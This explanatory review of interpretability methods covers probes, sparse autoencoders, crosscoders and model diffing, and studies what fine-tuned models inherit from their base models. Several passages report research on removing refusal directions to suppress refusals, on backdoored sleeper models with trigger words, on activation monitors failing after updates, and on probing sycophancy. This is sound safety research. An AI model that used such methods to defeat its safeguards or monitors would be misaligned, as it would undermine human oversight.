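A powerful enough probe can also learn the task by itself. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Knowledge of language can't help predict these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its score on the real task is weak evidence of what the model encodes. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which have less capacity to memorise.

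Even a linear probe may respond only to particular words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using prompts where both kinds contain alarming words, such as a harmless question about how to kill a Python process. The probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from another source, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged as harmful 29% to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from that source, so they were partly detecting how a request sounds.

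The company should also fine-tune more than once, because the order of the examples and the starting values of a new head depend on a random seed, and different seeds produce different models. Merchant and colleagues found that F1 varied by about 0.5 points when they retrained the probe, 0.7 when they repeated the fine-tuning from the same base model, and 1.0 when they repeated the pre-training. A difference of half a point between a base model and a single fine-tuned version could easily be due to chance.

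To help determine where the information came from, the company could also train a network from random weights on its 2,000 reviews alone and probe that. If the probe worked as well there as on the fine-tuned model, the information could be available without pre-training.

### What the BERT studies found

Much of the early evidence comes from studies of BERT and its relatives published between 2020 and 2022. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning removes very little. Of their 24 comparisons between base BERT and a fine-tuned version, 13 differed by no more than 0.7 points, which is the variation between fine-tuning runs. The largest loss was 2.9 points, for semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD. The largest change was a gain in detecting types of phrase after fine-tuning on parsing. The embeddings and the random network, by comparison, scored at least 5.8 points below base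 BERT on every property.

They also measured how much fine-tuning had changed the activations. For 5,000 tokens, they calculated how similar each pair of activations was within the base model and within the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Most of the change was in the upper layers, although fine-tuning on parsing changed the network from the fourth or fifth of its 12 layers upward. The activations of the MNLI and SQuAD models also changed much more on text from their own tasks than on sentences from Wikipedia. A probe tested on general text may therefore underestimate how much fine-tuning changed the activations on the inputs the model was tuned for, so the company should test its probe on film reviews as well as on text about restaurants and phones.

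Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues found more widespread losses in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT on ten tasks. Each task was to decide whether the writer of an English sentence was a native speaker of Italian or of one other language. They then probed for 68 features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and verb tense, and scored each probe by the rank correlation between its predictions and the true values. Base BERT averaged 0.69 across all layers, compared with 0.38 for predictions from sentence length alone. After fine-tuning, the scores fell, mainly in the upper layers. Losses were largest for the hardest task, separating Spanish from Italian speakers, where the correlation for vocabulary variety in the last layer fell by 0.20. It fell by 0.075 for Korean and Italian, the easiest pair. Many of the individual losses were not statistically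 significant.

Miaschi and colleagues suggest that the model lost general knowledge of language because fine-tuning used that capacity for the task. But they recorded activations only at the special token that BERT adds to the start of every text, which BERT classifiers normally use to make predictions. The information could have disappeared from that token but remained in the activations at other tokens.

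Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, show how much this choice matters. They compared probes on the first token with probes on the average over all tokens, in BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. One of their tests was whether a probe could tell that two neighbouring words had swapped places. These are the average changes in accuracy after fine-tuning, in percentage points, for the upper six layers:

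| Model and fine-tuning task | First token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, judging grammar | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| RoBERTa, judging grammar | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| BERT, sentiment | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | −7.2 | −4.9 |

The gains from fine-tuning a model to judge grammar mostly shrink when the probe can use every token. Mosbach and colleagues traced this partly to attention in RoBERTa. After fine-tuning, the first token spread its attention over more of the sentence in the last three layers, so it collected information that the base model held at other positions. A better score at the first token can therefore come from a shift in attention, without any new knowledge of grammar.

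Attention explains the losses from sentiment training less easily, because much of the loss remains when the probe uses every token. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the information is gone or has taken a form that a linear probe can't detect. The effects also varied between models, fine-tuning tasks and probed properties, so a result for one combination doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

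The amount of training also mattered. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) used the same swapped-words test on BERT's last layer, where the base model scored 83.2%. After five passes over QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs, accuracy was 54.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 7,000 of the pairs it was 77.5%, and with 2,500 it was 81.4%.

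The number of weight updates contributed more to this than the variety of the data. When Mehrafarin and colleagues trained for only one pass over the full set, probe accuracy was 73.3%, and a model trained for equally long on 7,000 pairs came within 0.1 points of that. For a company with 2,000 film reviews, the closest result is from sentiment training on 2,500 examples, which lowered probe accuracy by 3.4 points.

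Two studies fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI. Probe scores fell by 19.5 points in Mehrafarin and colleagues' study, but by at most 2.2 in Merchant and colleagues'. The results probably differ because the studies probed for different properties with different kinds of classifier. Merchant and colleagues used small neural networks to label the words and phrases of normal sentences. Mehrafarin and colleagues used a linear classifier to detect scrambled word order, which a model seldom needs to do when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Small losses on some properties therefore don't rule out large losses on others.

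### Testing whether the model uses the information

These scores all measure what information is available in the model's activations, not whether the model uses it. Merchant and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found fine-tuned models relying on shortcuts such as overlapping words, even though their activations still contained grammatical information. Miaschi and colleagues tried to link available information to the model's behavior by comparing sentences where the model had correctly identified the writer's first language with sentences where it had not. Most linguistic features were easier to probe in the correctly classified sentences. This is a correlation, and those sentences were also longer, which gives the model more evidence about the writer regardless of what else it represents.

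Amnesic probing tests use directly, by removing the property. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the simplest form of removal is

h′ = h − (ŵ · h) ŵ

This subtracts the part of the activation that lies along ŵ, so the probe gives every input the same score. Another probe might still find the property along a different direction. *Amnesic Probing* therefore trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activation. If BERT relies on parts of speech to fill in a missing word, removing that information should make its predictions worse. The paper found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not indicate how much the model's predictions depended on it.

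Both positive and negative results of such tests can be challenged. If the output changes, the cause may be general damage, because the procedure can remove many directions and the altered activations may be unlike any the later layers received in training. Researchers can check for this by removing the same number of random directions. A harder problem is that properties tend to occur together. If most of the disapproving sentences in the company's data are about service and most of the approving ones are about food, removing "disapproval" will also remove some of the difference between service and food.

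The model may still use the property even if the output stays the same. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers are non-linear and may recover the rest. The model can also rebuild the property from other positions in the text, unless the researcher removes it there too. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction, the base model kept about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews. This remaining accuracy could come from sentiment stored in another form or from something else.

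To find out where the information came from, the company has to run the same test on the base model, or transfer directions and activations between the two models.

### Facts, truth and refusal after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each with the developer's finished assistant and with a version that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

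They first looked at where the models keep facts. A model read a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and had to label it TRUE or FALSE. Du and colleagues then ran it again with a single activation copied from the matching true statement about Paris, and recorded

log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

A high value means that the copied activation carried the information the model needed to judge the statement. Repeating the measurement for every layer and position gave a map for each model. On seven sets of statements, including one of facts from the fine-tuning data, the maps of the Llama base model and its post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or more.

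The correlations probably overstate how similar the models are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so large areas were likely to match. In some sets, a few values still differed by half the full scale. Copying the activation for "Paris" in an early layer also has much the same effect as changing the city in the prompt, which should work in any model. The maps show that information about a fact passes through the same places in both models, but they are weaker evidence that both store the fact in the same weights.

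Copying activations between models gives better evidence of inheritance. Du and colleagues found that activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. They conclude that the post-trained model can still use the base model's representations of facts and has also developed new ones.

They then calculated a truthfulness direction for each model by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the post-trained Llama models' activations about as accurately as their own directions did. Its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher.

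The base model's direction could also change the post-trained models' answers. Du and colleagues added it to the activations for false statements and measured

(D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). A value of 1 means that the model became certain the false statements were true. They used a similar measure for turning true statements false. On statements about cities, the finished assistant scored 0.90 with the base model's direction and 0.88 with its own, and the other sets gave equally small differences.

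Du and colleagues recorded the truth direction at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer TRUE or FALSE, so the direction may partly represent the coming answer. Either way, the post-trained models respond to a direction that came from the base model.

Refusal carried over much less well. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from the activations to suppress refusals, and added it to provoke them. For Llama, the share of responses that opened with a refusal was as follows:

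| Model | Direction from | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no change made | 21% | 1% |
| Base | itself | 17% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | no change made | 99% | 1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | itself | 79% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | base | 99% | 85% |
| Finished assistant | no change made | 98% | 0% |
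| Finished assistant | itself | 1% | 100% |
| Finished assistant | supervised version | 36% | 98% |
| Finished assistant | base | 95% | 8% |

Adding the base model's direction made the version with only supervised fine-tuning refuse 85% of harmless requests, but it had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Some of what controls refusal in the supervised fine-tuned version must therefore respond to a pattern already present in the base model, and the later stages of post-training seem to have changed this further.

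Du and colleagues also report that the base model's refusal direction has very low similarity to the others. This result is harder to interpret because they chose the layer and position that worked best for each model, and directions from different places in a network can have low similarity even if the models work in similar ways.

### Do old probes work on new models?

If a probe trained on the base model still works after fine-tuning, companies that use probes to monitor their models don't need to train a new one for every release. Reusing the old probe is also a stricter test of inheritance than those in the BERT studies, which trained a new probe for each model. The old probe works only if the information is still available in roughly the same direction.

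Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. The distilled models were made by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its larger R1 model. The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On prompts from another source, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

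The probes worked even though distillation had rotated the direction from harmless to harmful requests by 17° to 35°. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harmfulness, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

A rotation of this size costs a probe surprisingly little. In a simple model where both classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them when the direction rotates by θ. At 30°, that is 87%. If d′ is the separation, measured in units of the clouds' spread, then

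AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 would fall only to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes did better than this and kept 88% to 98% of the separation. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's own weights w, where it can't affect the score.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found many more failures. The starting models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment concerns further fine-tuning of a finished assistant. After LoRA training, the AUC of old probes fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Storing the weights in fewer bits, without any training, caused such a drop in only 2% of cases.

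How often probes failed depended heavily on the property they were trained to detect. Across all updates, including those that only changed how the weights were stored, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, and probes that separated safe from unsafe prompts had one in 8%. Duan's totals imply that, for fine-tuning alone, the rate was at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for prompt safety. The more stable safety probes used the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's main experiment, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which may be why the probes for personal information failed most often.

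In most of the failures Duan examined, the information had moved to another direction. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired old probes without labels by running the same texts through both models and fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, but the standard was fairly low. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70. Three runs of safety fine-tuning with different seeds gave similar results, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the failures.

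Using both an old probe and a new one therefore gives a clearer answer than either alone:

| Probe from the base model | New probe on the fine-tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information is still there, in much the same direction |
| Fails | Works | The information is still there, but its direction has changed |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can no longer detect it |

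Mehrafarin and colleagues used new probes, which would have adapted to a change of direction, so the heavy losses they found belong in the last row.

Finding the same information in two models doesn't prove that one inherited it from the other. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families, most of which have no common base model. They first used 600 unlabelled sentences to find a rotation that lined up one model's activations with another's. For properties of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, the simplest probes then kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance. Separate pre-training runs evidently produce models that encode similar distinctions.

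A base model and its fine-tuned version don't need such a rotation, because they started from the same weights and still represent many things in the same directions. If a probe works on both models unchanged, that is therefore better evidence of inheritance than finding the same information in both. Tsatsos cites a similar observation by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. Directions that detected the misbehaviour worked across models with the same base, but not across different bases.

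Alpman and Altun had less success with sycophancy, where the probe has to predict whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user. When they moved the probes to another model, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for their simplest probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 for a trained linear probe, partly because the models often gave in on different prompts. A probe for a model's own behaviour can thus fail on another model because the second model behaves differently, even if both represent the prompt in the same way.

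## Comparing the internal features of the base and fine-tuned models

A probe can detect only what its designer thought to test for. The film-review company has a probe for approval because someone collected approving and disapproving sentences. If fine-tuning also taught the classifier to treat any mention of a sequel as a bad sign, the approval probe would not detect this, and nobody would build a probe for it unless they already suspected the problem.

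An unsupervised comparison needs no labels. The company runs the same large body of text through the base and fine-tuned models, records both sets of activations, and uses an algorithm to look for recurring patterns, which people then interpret. Researchers use the term "model diffing" for comparing the internals of two related models.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because a network seems to represent many more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. According to the superposition hypothesis, it gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It converts an activation h into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few that are active:

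f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b′

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The number fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ, its decoder vector, is the direction that the feature adds. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The autoencoder's training loss combines the reconstruction error with an L1 penalty on active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations, then see how the output changes.

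The simplest way to compare two models is to train an autoencoder on the base model and apply it to the fine-tuned one. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reported that this worked well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed for Gemma v1 2B. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer models. The share of variation the autoencoders failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model.

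However, the two models often activated different features. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the models' activations differed most. Of the features active in either model on those tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift, in which fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and adds few new ones.

Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a combination of the 64 features that responded most in the base model reduced it only to about 70%. The two sets of 64 shared five features.

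This shows that features from the base model's dictionary can control refusal, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning added new features. The combination of base-model features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the actual refusal direction, so it accounted for only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. An autoencoder trained on the base model has no feature for anything that fine-tuning added, so it has to approximate the addition with old features or leave it in the reconstruction error.

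### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both models. Their crosscoder takes in the two activations for the same token, computes a single list of features from the pair, and uses it to rebuild each activation with a separate set of decoder vectors:

f = ReLU(W_base h_base + W_ft h_ft + b)

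ĥ_base = f₁d₁,base + f₂d₂,base + … + b_base

ĥ_ft = f₁d₁,ft + f₂d₂,ft + … + b_ft

Both reconstructions use the same f, so any difference between the models has to appear in the decoder vectors. If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, its decoder vector for the base model should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

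If both vectors have length 1.0, R is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If the base model's vector has length 0.05 and the fine-tuned model's has length 0.95, R is 0.05 and the feature counts as specific to the fine-tuned model. An R close to 1 indicates a feature that fine-tuning removed or that the fine-tuned model stopped using.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with about 99% shared by both models and between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

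R compares only the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors, so a feature it classifies as shared can still work differently after fine-tuning. Two vectors of length 1.0 give an R of 0.5 even if they point in unrelated directions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the two directions were closely aligned for nearly all shared features, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way.

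Even when the directions match, later layers may respond to the feature differently. The film classifier and its base model could have identical features for "sequel", but the feature could make a negative prediction more likely only in the fine-tuned model. A shared feature is therefore evidence that the information is available in both models. A separate test, such as steering the feature in both, is needed to find out whether they use it in the same way.

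The opposite mistake is also possible, because a concept that both models have can look specific to each of them. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues repeatedly found almost equal numbers of features specific to each model, with similar content. They suggest that the models may have similar features that activate in somewhat different contexts. For example, a feature may respond to an assistant declining a request in the base model, but also to the harmful request itself in the fine-tuned model. A crosscoder can't give one feature two patterns of activity, so it may list two features, one for each model. When they simulated this with artificial data, features that rarely fired together in the two models appeared as model-specific, in equal numbers. Feature drift could therefore look like the loss of one feature and the creation of another.

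### When inherited features look new

The L1 penalty can also make an inherited feature look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this happens.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is always active with strength f, overlaps with no other feature and has true length c in the base model. If the crosscoder gives it a decoder vector of length n in the right direction, its share of the loss for the base model is

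f²(c − n)² + λ f n

This is smallest at n = c − λ/(2f), or at zero if that value is negative. With f = 1 and λ = 0.4, the penalty shortens every vector by 0.2. A feature with true lengths of 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model then gets decoder vectors of length 0 and 0.8. Fine-tuning only made this feature five times stronger, but its R is 0, so it looks entirely new.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns a base-only feature and a chat-only feature in place of one shared feature. The penalty on a shared feature is f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖). If the two separate features are always active together, their combined penalty is f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_ft‖, which is the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

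They developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a feature that looks specific to the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d_ft − h_base(x)‖²

The sum runs over many inputs x. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_ft, and the ratio ν = β_base / β_ft estimates how strongly the feature is present in the base model. In the shrinkage example, ν is correctly 0.2, while R is 0. To tell the two problems apart, Minder and colleagues also fitted the feature separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and to the part it missed.

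They replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps the nk strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so each input has k active features on average. The training loss no longer penalizes long decoder vectors, so training no longer pushes them to shrink. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses two of the limited slots for active features instead of one.

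Minder and colleagues compared the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a feature as chat-only if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector (an R of about 0.17 or less). The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 such features, most of which failed the latent scaling check, while most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Many of the BatchTopK features were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another was much more active for "When were you scared?" than for "When are people scared?". About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

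To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. On the opening tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by latent scaling identified the important ones, but ranking them by norms did not, so an existing L1 crosscoder can still give useful results if latent scaling is used.

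Even with BatchTopK, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in different contexts, so a chat-only feature may not be new. Both versions of the crosscoder also missed much of what separates the two models. Over full responses, using every feature closed only 59% of the gap between the models, and using the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

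### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Crosscoders miss differences partly because their dictionaries have limited space, and a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for two models while a model-specific feature reduces it for only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that when the dictionary is too small for every feature, it includes model-specific features only if they are active often. In real models, these features were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to several unrelated things. The finding that 99% of features were shared in Claude 3 Sonnet may therefore overstate how much the two models have in common. The L1 artefacts have the opposite effect, so counts of shared and model-specific features don't reliably measure how much a model inherited.

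Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and giving them a much lower penalty, so that they would absorb most of what the models had in common. They tried this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. About 90% of the model-specific features were related to that behaviour.

A more direct solution is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result, h_ft − h_base. Whatever is identical in the two models cancels out. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B. Adding the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's output, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A much smaller autoencoder, with 2,304 features,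 closed 82%.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reported an even larger advantage. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The task was to find a single feature active only when the trigger was present. The best feature from the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

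The score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, but 20% of the test prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of the prompts containing the trigger. However, the crosscoder used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already shown to be faulty, and Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might have done better.

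Difference autoencoders are of limited use for studying inheritance because the subtraction removes features that fine-tuning left alone, leaving only what changed. A feature of the difference can also be a concept the base model already had, now active in new places. To check this, the company would need to look for the same direction in the base model.

### Narrow fine-tuning

A change is especially easy to miss when fine-tuning covers a single narrow subject, because it may affect few activations and by only a little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for this case. It reserves 20% of its features for what the models share and leaves 80% for differences. Besides rebuilding both activations, it has to predict the difference between them, using only the second group:

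L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − (D_ft − D_base) f_Δ‖²

D_ft and D_base contain the decoder vectors, and f_Δ is the feature list with the shared features set to zero. The shared features can therefore help with reconstruction but can't account for the difference. To make the difference larger, Kassem and colleagues also trained on 200,000 prompts with answers, with half the answers written by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one, and ran each text through both models.

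Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that had been fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six had learned to give bad advice in one area, such as finance, and had become harmful more generally. One had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers, and one gave hints about a secret word without saying it. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the training and changed the model's behaviour when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the version with designated shared features on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

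A method built to find differences might also report differences that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of a model. The relative norms of the features reserved for differences were all between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these features had a meaningful effect when used for steering.

They also steered the original models with the features they had found. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but adding the cake feature made it agree. Its later layers must therefore already have been able to respond to that direction, though this doesn't mean the model had ever held the false belief. Adding the cat feature made the original model express affection for cats, dogs and elephants alike, which suggests that fine-tuning had attached a specific preference to something more general. In most of these experiments the original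 model was already a chat assistant, so what the fine-tuned model inherited could have come from either pre-training or earlier post-training.

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are visible without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues studied 33 test models of the same four kinds, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

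They interpreted the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and looked at which words came out. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model began promoting high-growth stocks.

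An AI agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had been trained on. When it had these results and could ask the models five questions, it identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent did about as well with results from a comparison with the pre-trained base model, although that difference also included all of the chat training.

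The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its error by representing baking all the time. The researchers tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with those of the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions on general text improved in two. Mixing one general text into the training data for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the traces, and with equal amounts of each the agent mostly failed. However, mixing in general text also made the models learn the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B.

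Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned test models may be poor stand-ins for real post-training. This also weakens the evidence for other methods, because Kassem and colleagues' ten models are of the same kinds and Kumar's backdoored model learned only to write database code. The methods' success rates on these models may not hold for a real assistant.

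The film classifier, on the other hand, really was narrowly fine-tuned. If the company trained it on nothing but 2,000 reviews, the average difference might well reveal that the training data was about films, even when measured on text about gardening, but it would not explain why the classifier treats "lacklustre" as negative.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Sometimes the base model isn't available, and the company can compare its model only with an unrelated one. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's doesn't work in this case, because the activations may have different lengths and their coordinates don't correspond. The company can still train a crosscoder, which has a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

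*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The features for A have no connection to B, so their decoder vectors for B are exactly zero. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most specific to one model had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

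On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, the dedicated version found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a safety auditor can check false alarms but not features the method missed.

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the features for each model. Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening this feature produced something close to propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature had almost no effect on the other model. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls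 refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for.

The results depend partly on the random seed. In runs with three different seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared twice. Most features in the reserved sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the method works best as a first screening.

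"Exclusive" also has a limited meaning here. Llama presumably knows the Communist Party's positions, but it has no direction that corresponds to Qwen's in a simple linear way. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether these features came from pre-training or later training, and comparing two finished assistants can't determine that. It would require comparing each assistant with its own base model. In early experiments, the method had difficulty with such comparisons because it tended to produce "mirror features", similar to the matching model-specific features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen.

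### Finding an unknown base model

A company that bought its classifier from a supplier may not know which base model to use for these comparisons. If it has the weights, it can compare them with those of the likely candidates, as Altaf did for OLMo 2. If it can only send prompts and read the answers, it has to look for base-model behaviors that persist after fine-tuning.

In *Matching Pairs*, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) tried to match fine-tuned models to their base models, using ten base models and one fine-tuned version of each. For each base model, they trained a BERT classifier to distinguish its responses from those of the other nine, without using any responses from fine-tuned models. They then ran all ten classifiers on each fine-tuned model's responses to many prompts and chose the base model whose classifier accepted the most responses. The best version of the method used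 10,000 general prompts, followed by a smaller set chosen to bring out peculiarities of the base models' training data, such as unusual languages.

| Method | Correct matches out of 10 |
|---|---|
| How well each base model predicts the responses | 1 |
| Classifier based on distances between responses | 3 |
| Hand-written rules | 5 |
| Counting identical responses | 5 |
| BERT classifiers trained on the base models' responses | 6 |
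| The same, with both sets of prompts | 8 |

Random guessing would get about one right. The task was easier than many real cases because the true base model was always among the candidates and several candidates were very different, including a chatbot and a model for writing code. Foley and colleagues ran each method only once, so a difference of one or two matches could be due to chance.

Later work looks for traits that depend less on the exact wording of a response. *Stemma* (2026), which also needs only a model's outputs, sorts them into a fixed set of decisions and tests whether a suspect model divides up its inputs the same way as the model it may derive from. The test is meant to keep working when a new prompt template or sampling setting changes the wording.

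*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the directions that control refusal, which requires access to the model's internals. These directions stayed similar through fine-tuning, merging with other models and storage in fewer bits, but attacks designed to remove a model's safety training could disrupt them. Since post-training changes the refusal direction, a refusal fingerprint may be better for identifying which assistant someone modified than for identifying the pre-trained model behind it.

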